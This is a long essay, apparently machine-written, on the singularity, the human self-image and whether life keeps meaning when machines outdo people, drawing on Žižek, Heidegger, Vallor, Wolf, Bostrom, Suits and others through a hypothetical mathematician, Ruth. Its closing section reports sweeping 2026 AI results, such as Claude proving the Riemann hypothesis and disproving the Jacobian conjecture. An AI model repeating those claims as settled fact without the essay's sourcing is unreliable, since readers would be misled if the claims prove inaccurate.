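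Baudrillard thought that things start to fade once people have a concept for them. His example was class struggle, which he said declined after Marx named it. But Marx and Engels published the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848, and the Russian Revolution, the great general strikes and most of the growth of trade unions came later, partly because workers had read Marx. Baudrillard was more accurate about globalisation. He suggested in 2007 that it was perhaps already past its height, and trade as a share of the world economy has barely risen since 2008.

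Baudrillard also wrote about the disappearance of the philosophical subject. *Jean Baudrillard* (dusan, 2012), a short summary on the website Monoskop, quotes him as blaming it on a "pulverization of consciousness into all the interstices of reality". This could describe someone who relies on a phone for memory, a map app for directions and a recommendation system for taste. The phrase describes a familiar feeling well, but if the subject had disappeared altogether, nobody would be there to have that feeling. Baudrillard therefore needs to say how much of the subject has disappeared and how anyone could tell.

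Kirilenko (2020), in *Two Modes of Singularity*, adopts Baudrillard's idea of disappearance and argues that the human being disappears in the technological singularity. The paper contrasts this with the "singular anthropology" of the Moscow philosopher Fyodor Girenok, who sees the human being as the singularity. Girenok holds that humans came into existence through a series of "explosions of hallucinations" that added imaginary things to the real ones, and that people have dreamed while awake ever since. Kirilenko says that this explosion continues and produces history, while the technological one would end history.

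About 40,000 years ago, somebody in what is now Germany carved a mammoth tusk into a figure with a human body and a lion's head. No such creature existed, so the carver must have imagined it. Kirilenko thinks digital technology collapses the distance between this inner world and the outer one, and leaves people with only one way of understanding themselves.

Kirilenko is too confident about the future. He writes that nobody can name the scenario of the technological singularity or predict what follows it, yet he claims in the same sentence that it will certainly lead to the disappearance of the human. As evidence that humans are already fading, he says that culture has become "bright but empty" and that artists chase economic success and online reactions, but he names no artwork and no earlier period for comparison.

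Girenok's definition has run into another difficulty since 2020. Engineers now speak of "hallucinations" when a language model describes books or court cases that don't exist. If humans are the beings who add imaginary things to reality, the models seem to fit his definition. Girenok could reply that a false output isn't a dream, because nobody is dreaming it. But then experience rather than hallucination makes humans special, and he would need a reason to think that a technological singularity would take experience away from people.

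### Minds without walls

In *Hegel in a Wired Brain* (2020), Slavoj Žižek, a Slovenian philosopher influenced by Hegel and psychoanalysis, asks what would happen if implants connected brains to computers and, through them, to one another. An edited extract in the New Statesman sets out the main arguments. In an article quoted on the blog New Savanna (2020), he uses "Singularity" for a "divine-like global space of shared awareness" and attributes the idea to Kurzweil. This is closer to the global brain than to Kurzweil's own account, in which people gain memory and perception but remain individuals.

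Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, has promised "consensual telepathy", in which people would share their thoughts without having to put them into words. Žižek objects that a thought isn't finished until it is put into words. He argues that people have only a vague intention before they speak, and find out what they meant by saying it. A direct link would therefore transmit only the vague intention.

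Studies of brain damage count against the strong form of this claim. People with global aphasia have lost almost all ability to speak or understand speech. Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley found in a 2016 review that some of these people can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what someone else believes. So much thinking doesn't need words. Žižek is still right that putting a thought into words often changes it, for example when someone writes a difficult letter.

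He makes a similar point about sex. In the medieval tradition of courtly love, lovers put off fulfilment for as long as they could, and the obstacles became part of the pleasure. A link that gave each person direct access to the other's sensations would remove the obstacles. This seems to assume that people wouldn't invent new ones, even though courtly lovers invented obstacles they didn't need.

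Žižek's argument about privacy is better. Musk said in 2017 that an implant would share nothing unless its owner willed it. According to the New Statesman extract, Žižek asks how the owner would know. The implant reads brain activity, and people can't feel their neurons firing, so they might not notice when somebody else was reading it. They could still feel like independent individuals while another person steered them.

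The first Neuralink patient used his implant to move a cursor and play chess, which is far from sharing thoughts. But in 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford worked with four people who had lost much of their ability to speak or move, and decoded sentences that they only imagined saying. The system also picked up some inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce, such as when they silently counted shapes on a screen. Musk's assurance therefore depends on how engineers design the device, not on a fact about brains. The Stanford group built in a safeguard, a password that the user has to think before decoding begins. Whether people keep their mental privacy will depend on who controls such safeguards, which is also Žižek's question.

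He makes two conflicting claims about escape. He says that no withdrawal is possible, and calls it utopian to think that people will be able to connect and disconnect as they please. He also says that the ability to isolate oneself will become a new form of freedom and power. Perhaps he means that only a few people will have this ability, but that would be a prediction about politics, and the nature of minds doesn't guarantee it.

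The hardest part of the book concerns the unconscious. The PopMatters reviewer says Žižek wants to know how direct neural links will handle it. Zizek (2025) later illustrated what he means with a crime plot. A criminal claims that many people saw him somewhere else during the crime. A woman who was there didn't see him and could destroy his alibi, but she doesn't realize she knows anything important. Žižek thinks that every self-aware mind contains such "unknown knowledge" and that there would be no self without it.

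If he is right, a link that opened the whole mind to inspection would leave nobody to share it. But this premise comes from psychoanalysis, and neuroscience hasn't confirmed it. The plot suggests a milder result. When a detective asks the woman the right question, she becomes aware of what she already knew, and she is still a subject afterwards. A machine that could ask such questions about everyone, before they had thought of them, would change who has power over whom, but it wouldn't necessarily dissolve anyone's self.

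Žižek compares the surveillance economy he describes to the ideas of the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, but in *Rezension*, a review of the German edition, Rieger (2020) finds no match between the two.

### People as a resource

Martin Heidegger worried about a change that requires no implant. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, first published in German in 1954, he argued that technology is above all a way in which things appear to people. An old windmill turns when the wind blows but stores no energy. A hydroelectric plant on the Rhine makes the river a supplier of water pressure, which is used to generate electricity for other uses. Heidegger called things that appear in this way, as on call for further use, "standing-reserve". He called the way of seeing that makes everything appear like this *Gestell*, which English translators render as "Enframing".

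Heidegger thought people were also treated as standing-reserve, meaning resources kept ready for use. He mentioned talk of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic. He also described a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now works for the timber industry, which supplies cellulose for the paper on which newspapers print opinions for their readers. But he thought people never become *mere* standing-reserve, because they take part in ordering everything else. He saw their complete reduction to it as a danger that technology was bringing closer.

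Hecker's Cambridge dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), applies this to superintelligence. Nick Bostrom imagined an AI told to make paperclips that turns everything it can reach, including people, into material for them. Hecker sees this machine as the embodiment of Enframing, since it treats everything only as something to use. Hecker argues that the researchers who fear it have a similar outlook. They call the brain a "blob of matter" and infer that engineers must be able to reproduce it, because they assume that people can rebuild whatever exists in nature.

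The comparison is illuminating, but it doesn't refute the researchers. Somebody can believe that brains consist of matter and still love their children. The paperclip machine is dangerous because of what it does, however the world appears to it. Hecker says that the problem of giving AI human values is really about what the machine recognises as real, for example whether it sees human beings or only atoms. Engineers would have to solve that problem however it is described.

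Heidegger argued that modern technology stops us from understanding nature as anything but a resource. Plunkett (2024) identifies this "totalizing" character as central to his complaint. The theory is hard to test because Heidegger had an answer for every counterexample. When he imagined someone replying that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, he answered that it is there only for tour groups sent by the holiday industry. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, following the view of the Māori people living along it, who regard the river as their ancestor. The country also has many hydroelectric plants. Either New Zealanders can see a river in more than one way, which contradicts Heidegger's claim, or the claim is compatible with anything people do and cannot be tested.

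History also poses a difficulty for Heidegger's account, because slave owners treated people as a resource long before there were power stations. Haraway notes that scholars regard the slave plantation as a model for the later factory system, which suggests that some people learned to treat others as material before they built the machines. Heidegger would reply that the outlook can come before the equipment, as he said of modern physics. But he said very little about the owners who profited from the plantation.

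Readers also disagree about how much hope Heidegger left. Hecker calls the late Heidegger deeply fatalistic. Thomson, in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, finds in his work a future that is "dangerous but still promising". Heidegger's own wording favours Thomson's reading, since he wrote that the way things reveal themselves to people is "never a fate that compels".

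Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, objects that Heidegger treated the history of European technology as the history of all technology. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), Hui introduces the word "cosmotechnics" for the way a culture joins its picture of the universe to its moral order through what it makes and does. He discusses an old Daoist story about a butcher whose knife has stayed sharp for nineteen years because he follows the spaces between the joints and never hacks at bone. The butcher says that he cares about the Dao, the way of things, which goes beyond skill. For Hui, stories like this show that using a tool well has meant different things in different places. On this view, there is no single line of technological development that all humanity has to follow, and no single end point.

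Hui's case is strong about the past but weaker about the present. Chinese and American laboratories build their language models on the same basic design, the transformer, and each side copies what works for the other. Vinge's argument about competition explains this without appealing to anyone's picture of the universe. Hui can answer that this sameness is the loss he describes, and that he is calling for alternatives, not reporting them. A few alternatives do exist. Many Amish communities in the United States decide together whether a device would weaken their common life, and some keep a telephone in a shared hut so that it stays out of the home. They have managed this for generations, though they depend for their defense on a country that uses every technology it can get.

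### A smaller idea of the human

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks that part of the damage comes from the word "superhuman". In her 2024 essay *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference why he called AI superhuman when it lacks consciousness, empathy and moral intelligence. Before she could finish, he asked, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" Vallor concluded that they disagreed about what human beings can do, not about machines.

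She argues, roughly, that "superhuman" means human, only more so. Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as we do, as well as being strong, whereas nobody calls cheetahs superhuman for outrunning us. Bengio's website defines superhuman AI as a system that outperforms people at "a vast array of tasks". In her view, anyone who calls such a system superhuman has already accepted that being human means completing tasks.

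She finds the same narrowing in definitions of AGI. The older goal was a machine equal to the human mind. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which excludes unpaid activities such as playing with a child. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) supports part of her argument, saying that definitions of AGI present choices about values as technical matters.

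In 2025 Vallor went further and compared general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, sympathised with much of this but argued that she had missed AGI's economic meaning. If AGI is a term about work and money, it doesn't matter whether general intelligence exists in the brain, because an employer can replace a worker without settling what intelligence is.

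Her argument about "superhuman" also proves less than it seems to. English speakers use the word for single abilities, such as a nurse's superhuman patience, and chess players have called their computers superhuman for years without thinking that the machines have fuller lives than their own. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* proposes describing AI more carefully, as combining superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others. This description keeps the comparison with humans without suggesting that the machine is a better version of us.

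Still, observation could support Vallor's claim that this way of talking "slowly corrodes our own self-understanding". Her evidence is that when she tells audiences that ChatGPT is only generating likely words, somebody usually answers, quite seriously, "But so are we." People willing to say so at a lecture on AI may not be typical, and some may have believed it before ChatGPT existed.

Psychologists have begun to study the question, with mixed results. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) had some people read about advances in AI and others read about something else. The first group rated the traits that machines seem to lack as more essential to being human. This fits a hope that Vallor takes from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who noticed that people came to value cooking more after the microwave had made it unnecessary. But Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill found in *AI-induced dehumanization*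 (2024) that when people saw machines as having social and emotional abilities, they came to see other people as less human and were more willing to accept the mistreatment of others.

The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how human the machine appears. A program that is good at solving problems may remind people of their other qualities, while one that seems to have feelings may make feelings seem less valuable. If so, Vallor has focused on the wrong machines, and a friendly companion that never claims to be superhuman could do more harm to people's idea of themselves than a system that outperforms them at mathematics. But the experiments measured what people thought soon after reading a text or seeing a machine, and the damage she describes would take years.

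## Would human life still have meaning if machines did everything better?

Vallor fears that people who compare themselves with superhuman machines will come to think less of being human. Some would dread the singularity even if that didn't happen and everything else went well, so that people survived, kept their own minds and got whatever they needed from machines. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman (2026) describes being struck about once a week since ChatGPT came out by the thought that everyone may someday lose their job.

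The philosopher Lederman grew up seeing discoveries as the "grand prizes of life". As a child, he loved the polar explorers Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott, but he already saw them as the last of their kind, because so little of the earth was left to discover. He suspects that the exploration of ideas is now coming to a similar end.

### The argument from redundancy

A person is redundant when nobody needs anything that person does, because machines would do it as well or better. The fear that redundancy would empty people's lives rests on a short argument:

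1. A life has meaning only if the person makes contributions that make a difference.
2. After a singularity, no human contribution makes a difference, because machines could do everything at least as well.
3. Therefore, after a singularity, no human life has meaning.

A mathematician might have spent ten years on an open problem and expect to need two more, when a machine could solve it overnight.

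Whether the second premise is true of Ruth depends on whether anyone asks the machine. If nobody does, her proof will be the first, and in two years people will know something new, though the machine could have told them tomorrow. If the result matters to anyone, they have a reason to ask now, and if it doesn't, her proof won't do much good. People might leave the problem to Ruth as a favour, but she might find that hard to live with.

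The first premise is less secure, because "make a difference" can mean two things. Suppose two equally good surgeons are on call and one of them saves a patient. That surgeon saved a life, but the outcome would have been no worse without them, because the other surgeon would have done the same. Still, few people would call the operation pointless.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised by Thaddeus Metz in June 2026) describes a similar dispute on a larger scale. Quentin Smith argued that if space is infinite and every part of it has some value, the universe already contains infinite value, and nothing anyone does can add to it. One reply is that meaning comes from being the source of something valuable, even if the total stays the same. By that standard, the surgeon's work and Ruth's proof both have meaning.

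However, this reply applies only to work that harms nobody when a person does it slowly or badly. That includes pure mathematics but not most of medicine, because once a machine operates more safely than either surgeon, a surgeon who insists on operating puts the patient at risk.

### What theories of meaning require

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) gives one of the most influential accounts of meaning in life. She argues that it arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", which requires people to care about something worth caring about and engage with it actively. In her view, someone who happily does crossword puzzles all day doesn't find meaning in them because the puzzles aren't worth caring about, and neither does someone who does valuable work but finds it boring.

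Active engagement can mean creating or promoting something, but Wolf also includes protecting, honouring and affirming it. Ruth could still study and teach the theorem after a machine had proved it. Wolf's examples include visiting her brother in hospital and staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume. A machine could sew a better costume, but it could not visit Wolf's brother as his sister.

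Wolf has also said that a project must at least partly succeed. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout summarises three lives that fall short of being meaningful, taken from one of her earlier essays. The Blob is passive, the Useless is busy with something worthless, and the Bankrupt has a good project that fails. One of her examples of the Bankrupt is a scientist whose life's work becomes useless because someone else announces the same breakthrough a few weeks earlier.

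That is nearly Ruth's position. If her project is to settle the problem, the machine's proof immediately makes it pointless. If she wants to understand why the theorem is true, the proof may help her. Her work also remains more than a pastime, because the theorem is as deep as it was before. Most mathematicians presumably want both to understand a problem and to settle it, so Ruth would keep only part of what her work meant to her.

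Metz's own theory is more demanding. Hammerton (2024), in a review of Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, explains that the theory requires people to orient themselves toward the good in a way that actually produces value. Under consequentialist theories, which are stricter still, a life has meaning to the extent that it improves the world.

Subjective theories make meaning depend on each person's own attitudes, for example on whether they achieve the goals they rank highest. On these theories, Ruth needs only to care about something she can still do. Critics say this standard is too low, since a life devoted to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on one's head would meet it. But subjective theories can also be harsher than Wolf's. If Ruth's highest goal was to prove the theorem first, she can find no consolation in them until she wants something else.

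A few recent philosophers in Metz's survey think that being loved, or even resting, can give a life some meaning.

| Source of meaning | What happens to Ruth when the machine solves her problem |
| --- | --- |
| Improving the world | She loses it, unless she can still do some good elsewhere |
| Turning toward the good and producing value (Metz) | She keeps it only if her own understanding counts as value produced |
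| Active engagement with something worthwhile (Wolf) | She keeps it as far as she wanted to understand the theorem |
| Achieving one's own highest goals | It depends on what she wants |
| Being loved | She keeps it |

The argument from redundancy is therefore too strong. Its first premise holds only if a life's meaning depends on its results, and many philosophers deny that. Ruth has still lost something, though, because other people no longer have a reason to want her proof.

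### The achievement gap

People can lose some of that even while they keep their jobs. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that automation can take the achievement out of work. They say that four things affect how great an achievement is:

- how valuable the result is
- how far the person caused it, as opposed to luck
- what it cost in time, effort and stress
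- whether the person chose to do it

Lottery winners haven't achieved their wealth, because it came from luck. The sacrifice behind an achievement can include more than the effort made at the time. A professional may suffer less in a marathon than a first-time runner, but has already spent years training for it.

Danaher and Nyholm think automation weakens the first three. How much Ruth loses depends on the role she has left. If the machine works alone, the proof isn't her achievement. If she chooses the problem and directs the machine, she keeps some credit, but she can't claim the ideas in the proof, just as the programmers of the Go program AlphaGo couldn't claim its moves. If she only keeps the machine running, her work is necessary, but she isn't doing the mathematics. And if the machine sends her a small step to check, she is closer to a warehouse worker who follows a route planned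 by an algorithm.

The fourth factor could improve. Most people today work because they need the money. If machines provided for everyone, people could choose what to achieve.

Danaher and Nyholm suggest several remedies. Companies could give workers more freedom, encourage them to see the result as a team achievement, or leave them a part of the work that customers value for its human touch, such as carving patterns into machine-made furniture. People could also look for achievement outside work, in sport, art or family projects. But Danaher and Nyholm admit that machines could create the same gap in achievement there.

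Tigard (2021), in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, agrees that automation threatens achievement at work but finds the idea of a "gap" ambiguous. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, also finds an ambiguity and separates a weak version of the thesis, in which gaps may appear, from a strong one. The weak version is hard to deny. But a gap in one task doesn't show that people achieve less overall, because they may move on to harder tasks, as mathematicians did when calculators took over arithmetic. After a singularity, moving on to harder tasks would no longer avoid the problem, since machines would be better at those too.

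Optimists often reply that work was never the only source of meaning, and that people can turn to family, clubs or hobbies. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, thinks they overlook how meaning builds up over a person's history. Ruth, for example, has spent her adult life becoming a mathematician, and her friendships, habits and self-respect all grew up around mathematics. Gardening might be just as good a way to spend a life, but it can't replace the life she has already built.

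Scripter expects AI to destroy such sources of meaning quickly and for many people at once. This is convincing about what the first generation could lose, but it doesn't show that their grandchildren would live worse lives, because people who grew up without careers would have built their histories around something else.

### Bostrom's five layers

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which human effort has no practical use and people can redesign their own nature.

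Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs. Ruth loses her post, but she can still study the theorem, and she has to do the work herself if she wants to understand it. He thinks a good leisure culture could solve this problem by educating people for art, nature, games and conversation instead of employment.

Under deep redundancy, effort is pointless outside work too. Tiny robots keep people fit while they sleep, and a machine can put knowledge directly into their brains. Under Wolf's theory, Ruth still had the project of understanding the theorem for herself, but the machine could now give her a complete understanding of it overnight.

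In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compared everyday needs, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. He wanted to know what would give people's lives a shape once those needs were gone. His answer has five layers, which The Independent calls "five rings of defence":

1. **Pleasure.** Ruth could feel wonderful all the time. Bostrom thinks people dismiss this too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress.
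2. **Rich experience.** She could take pleasure in something that deserves it, such as the beauty of the machine's proof, perhaps with an enlarged mind that sees far more in it.
3. **Activity for its own sake.** She could work through the mathematics because she values doing it, whatever comes of it.
4. **Artificial purpose.** She could set herself the goal of proving the theorem without help, as golfers set themselves the goal of getting a ball into a hole with a club.
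5. **Ties to other people and their culture.** Someone she cares about could want her, and not a machine, to do it.

The fifth layer is the most interesting because it gives Ruth a reason she didn't make up. Suppose her old teacher would love to see her find the proof herself. If she wants to please him, she can't leave it to the machine. Bostrom admits that the bare example is "a bit hokey perhaps", but he thinks traditions often work this way. Robots that performed a family's rituals would not be keeping up the family's tradition. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, added that a couple might feel let down if a friend had an AI write a speech for their wedding, however good it was.

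In his *Book Review*, Scott Alexander reads Bostrom's layers as answers to people with increasingly strict rules about which sources of meaning count as cheating. He finds the answers gimmicky once these people insist on making a positive difference. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbed Everest, so that the climb would save someone from sadness.

That does sound like a trick, because the first person wants the climb only to give the second a purpose. But people already have many wishes that only another person can fulfill, without inventing them. A child in a school play wants her father in the audience, and a robot that clapped at all the right moments would not replace him. A singularity would not by itself remove such wishes.

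They could fade, however. Bostrom expects AI companions to become better company than many people, and he isn't sure that preferring humans is more than a habit of his generation. If the child came to prefer a robot in the audience, her father would lose his reason to go. The fifth layer lasts only as long as people keep wanting one another, and people who can edit their own desires could remove that one too.

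Bostrom also answers Metz by arguing that people who can no longer produce anything good can still love and appreciate what is good, and he asks why that shouldn't be enough. His own theory, which he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", allows a life to be meaningful in this way. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend the theory against its rivals. Nor does he say how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning, which people would have to know to judge whether the exchange was worth it.

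Bostrom also suspects that urgent problems such as hunger and war keep people from noticing what he calls "quiet values". Without those problems, people might see more reason to honour their ancestors or to give a friendship a beautiful shape. This is psychologically plausible, since people with a sick child rarely think about the shape of their friendships. But nobody knows whether the quiet values matter enough to fill a life, because nobody has lived for long without urgent problems, or in a society where everyone was free of them.

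### Games and real stakes

If Ruth tries to prove the theorem without the machine, she is playing a game by the definition of the philosopher Bernard Suits. In *The Grasshopper*, Suits (1978) called playing a game "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they accept a rule against it so that they can play golf. Suits argued that if machines met every need, playing games would be the only thing left worth doing, and that game playing is therefore the ideal of human existence. One of his imaginary utopians, William Seeker, searches for scientific truths even though the computers already contain them all.

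This helps with a problem in Danaher and Nyholm's account of achievement. They say that effort or sacrifice adds to an achievement only if it isn't arbitrary, so Ruth can't make her proof more impressive by writing it with her left hand. Refusing the machine's help might seem just as arbitrary. In a game, however, the difficulty has a point, since the activity wouldn't exist without it. Danaher and Nyholm say that the Go champion Lee Sedol deserved praise for the excellence he showed, although winning at Go made the world neither better nor worse. Ruth's unaided proof could be the same sort of achievement, though it would no longer be a discovery.

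Critics object that obstacles people choose for themselves don't create real stakes. If Ruth fails, nothing happens outside the game, and she can always look up the answer.

Suits saw the difficulty, and at the end of his book the utopians decide that a life of mere games isn't worth living and persuade themselves that their work is necessary after all. Research Outreach describes this as a choice between "mass delusion and existential oblivion", and reports a more hopeful answer from the philosopher Deborah Vossen. She suggests that the goal of life is to be fully absorbed, or "in the zone", and that utopians would have the task of designing magnificent games to bring this about. Her answer addresses boredom better than it addresses the objection, since people can be in the zone when nothing is at stake.

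Most serious work is serious because someone will suffer if it fails. Suppose Ruth had studied childhood leukaemia instead of pure mathematics, and a machine found the cure overnight. She would lose the project that had given her life its purpose, but she ought to be delighted. Anyone who held back the cure to protect her purpose would be letting children die for it. People may miss such work when it's gone, as some veterans miss the comradeship of war, but that isn't a good reason to want the suffering back.

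Alexander raises a different problem, that the games themselves might not survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could read an athlete's genes and training plan and always predict exactly how much they would lift, everyone could know the result before the contest began. Team sports would be harder to predict, and Ruth's game would probably survive too, since she could agree not to ask whether she was going to succeed.

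Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. This would bring back stakes, and Alexander likes the idea, but he asks what should happen if the dying climber changes his mind and shouts for help. If rescue is allowed, the danger was not fully real, but if it is forbidden, a society that could easily save him lets him die to preserve the risk.

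### Meaning in the present

David Chapman, an American writer on meaning, thinks that people who worry about redundancy are looking for meaning in the wrong place. *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (Chapman, 2026) considers a future in which AI solves all our problems. (A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts doom.) Vinge thought nobody could see past the singularity, but Chapman replies that people can still imagine what they would do after it, since they wouldn't be very different if they survived and remained human.

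Chapman mainly argues that meaning exists only in what is happening here and now. People who feel that ordinary meanings aren't good enough often look for better ones elsewhere, such as in a hoped-for future. Superintelligence might end that kind of hope by leaving them nothing to look forward to. Chapman thinks this could be a good thing, because hope makes people undervalue the life they have, and they would still have the present.

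Chapman also points out that meanings change all the time. An affair that once seemed to matter more than anything may mean little years later, and most of the public quarrels of a few years ago are forgotten. New meanings have always replaced the old ones, and Chapman expects the same after a singularity. He thinks life might even become more meaningful.

Chapman's argument works well for some of what Ruth does. When she is absorbed in a calculation, the machine in the next room doesn't make that hour less worthwhile. But she is absorbed partly because she is getting closer to a proof, so the hour depends on something she expects later. Chess players, Chapman could answer, also aim at checkmate without thinking that only the checkmate makes the game worthwhile, but they still need it as a goal. Living in the present doesn't remove the need for goals, so Chapman still needs something like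 Suits's games or Bostrom's ties between people to supply them.

His evidence that new meanings always appear comes from a world in which people have always needed one another's work, so it may not apply to a world in which they don't. The speed of the change matters too. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Cowen (2026) started from the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one at a time until people wonder whether it is still the same ship. He sees strong AI as a continuum rather than a single point. If he is right, people may be able to replace their sources of meaning one by one, as Chapman expects. Scripter fears that they will lose most of those sources at once.

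Chapman also says that work is meaningful only for a minority, a point the argument from redundancy tends to hide. Many people, he says, like the company at work but find the work itself tedious. For them he imagines an improved version of village life, with the company but without the tedium. A reviewer of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) on the blog Bayesian Investor similarly objects that Bostrom asks his question about people much like himself, academics in rich Western societies. The reviewer adds that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and finds it odd that Bostrom treats this as a minor detail.

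Ruth and Lederman are among the minority who love their work, as are most people who write about meaning. A bored clerk with a secure income might mostly be relieved to be replaced. But even a clerk who hates filing may be proud of supporting a family, and would lose that source of pride if machines provided for everyone.

### If nobody had to die

Kurzweil expects technology to end death as well as work. Immortality raises a separate worry, because a person who lived forever could have plenty of useful things to do and still find life empty.

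Philosophers disagree about whether immortality would give life meaning or take it away. Leo Tolstoy thought that nothing was worth doing unless it made a permanent difference, which would require people to be immortal. Others think that immortality would make life meaningless. Wolf (1998), in *Life, meaning of*, wrote that it isn't obvious how immortality could determine whether life has meaning. Making a pointless life longer doesn't give it a point, and it is just as unclear why extra years should ruin a good life.

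In 1973 the English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that any immortal person would face a dilemma. His example was Elina Makropulos, a woman in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir and been 42 for three centuries. She has become bored and cold, and finally refuses to take the elixir again. If her character stays the same, everything that could interest a person like her will eventually have happened. If it changes enough for her to find new interests, it is doubtful that the later person is still her, or that she has any reason now to want that person's life.

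Even a mathematician would run into repetition, although there are infinitely many theorems. A brain of fixed size can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states, so in an endless life Ruth would eventually have every thought again. She could avoid this by enlarging her brain forever, but then she would face the second half of Williams's dilemma.

However, this applies only to a life that never ends, and medicine could at most offer a very long one. If nobody aged but everyone had a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal accident each year, half of them would die within about 1,400 years, which is too soon for Ruth to run out of theorems.

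John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, replied to Williams that only some pleasures exhaust themselves, like climbing a mountain just to show that one can. People can return again and again to others, such as good food, music, sex and prayer, if they leave enough time in between. He argued that an endless life with a good mixture of these repeatable pleasures need not become boring. Bostrom agrees, and suggests that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one they drank a century earlier.

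Williams would probably say that tea is pleasant for someone already alive but is no reason to stay alive. He thought people need desires strong enough to carry them forward, such as Ruth's desire to understand her problem. But solving problems is repeatable too, because each new problem differs from the last. Elina may also be miserable simply because everyone she loved grew old and died, which would not happen if everybody took the elixir. Her case is a good argument for letting people stop when they have had enough, but not for making everyone stop at eighty.

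Metz doubts that boredom would make a life meaningless, because someone who volunteered to be bored forever to spare others from boredom would be making a meaningful sacrifice.

Another objection is that a life without an end would have no shape, like a novel that goes on forever. Fischer answers that such a life could be more like a series of short stories. Ruth's years as a mathematician could have a beginning, a middle and an end, even if she then became a cellist.

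Existentialist philosophers have given a different reason to value death, which is that it makes choices matter. Ruth spent ten years on her problem that she could have spent on something else. If she had forever, she could do everything else later, and she would seem to give up nothing by choosing it. Sarosiek goes further, arguing against Kurzweil that living things assign value to whatever sustains or threatens their fragile bodies, so an immortal being could process information forever but could no longer experience the world as something that matters.

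The weaker claim is partly right. Deadlines help people focus, and an immortal Ruth might put off her problem for a century. But as Metz notes, urgency depends on what people believe about death. People who were immortal without knowing it would still feel that time was short. Many chances would also pass if nobody died. Ruth's daughter is six for only one year, and if Ruth missed that year, she couldn't get it back by living longer.

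That example also counts against Sarosiek's stronger claim. Someone who could not die could still lose a friendship, a reputation or a child's trust, and would have good reason to care about them. Fragile bodies may explain how living things first came to value anything, but people wouldn't necessarily stop caring about everything else once their bodies were safe.

A few kinds of meaning would disappear along with death. Nobody could risk their life for another person or save someone else's. Firefighters would lose the best part of their calling, as Ruth would have if she had studied leukaemia, but they would have the same reason to be glad.

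## What happens to people's sense of purpose where machines already surpass them?

In 2026, real mathematicians lost problems to machines overnight, as the imaginary Ruth did. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the pseudonymous djbinder (2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Mentions measure a problem's fame better than its difficulty, but the count is still relevant to purpose because people build careers around famous problems.

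In July, days before the International Congress of Mathematicians, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture with an equation short enough to fit in a tweet. Terence Tao, the best-known living mathematician, told the congress that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices", as Howlett (2026) reports in *The summer AI ate math*. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids can break down.

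On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counted 63 percent of them as full solutions, and that each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT computing on average. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The computer-checked proof is 17.4 million lines of code long, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A month earlier, Tao had guessed that humans and AI would prove it together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

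### Why some go on and others grieve

One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for most of her career. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, also a computer scientist, describes her reaction in *Shtetl-Optimized* (Aaronson, 2026). Their nine-year-old son teased her that a robot had solved her problem. She texted Aaronson about the paper, which she found almost impossible to read without AI help. She thought there might still be a more natural proof, using a tool she already knew. She also imagined a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out.

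So within a day Moshkovitz had lost the chance to prove the conjecture first and had found a new question about it. This is roughly what we would expect from Wolf's theory of meaning, since the conjecture was as worthwhile as before and she could still engage with it. Aaronson mentions two other comforts: she had always believed the conjecture when many colleagues doubted it, and everyone else in the field was in the same position. The second comfort concerns status, and she wouldn't have had it if AI had solved only her problem.

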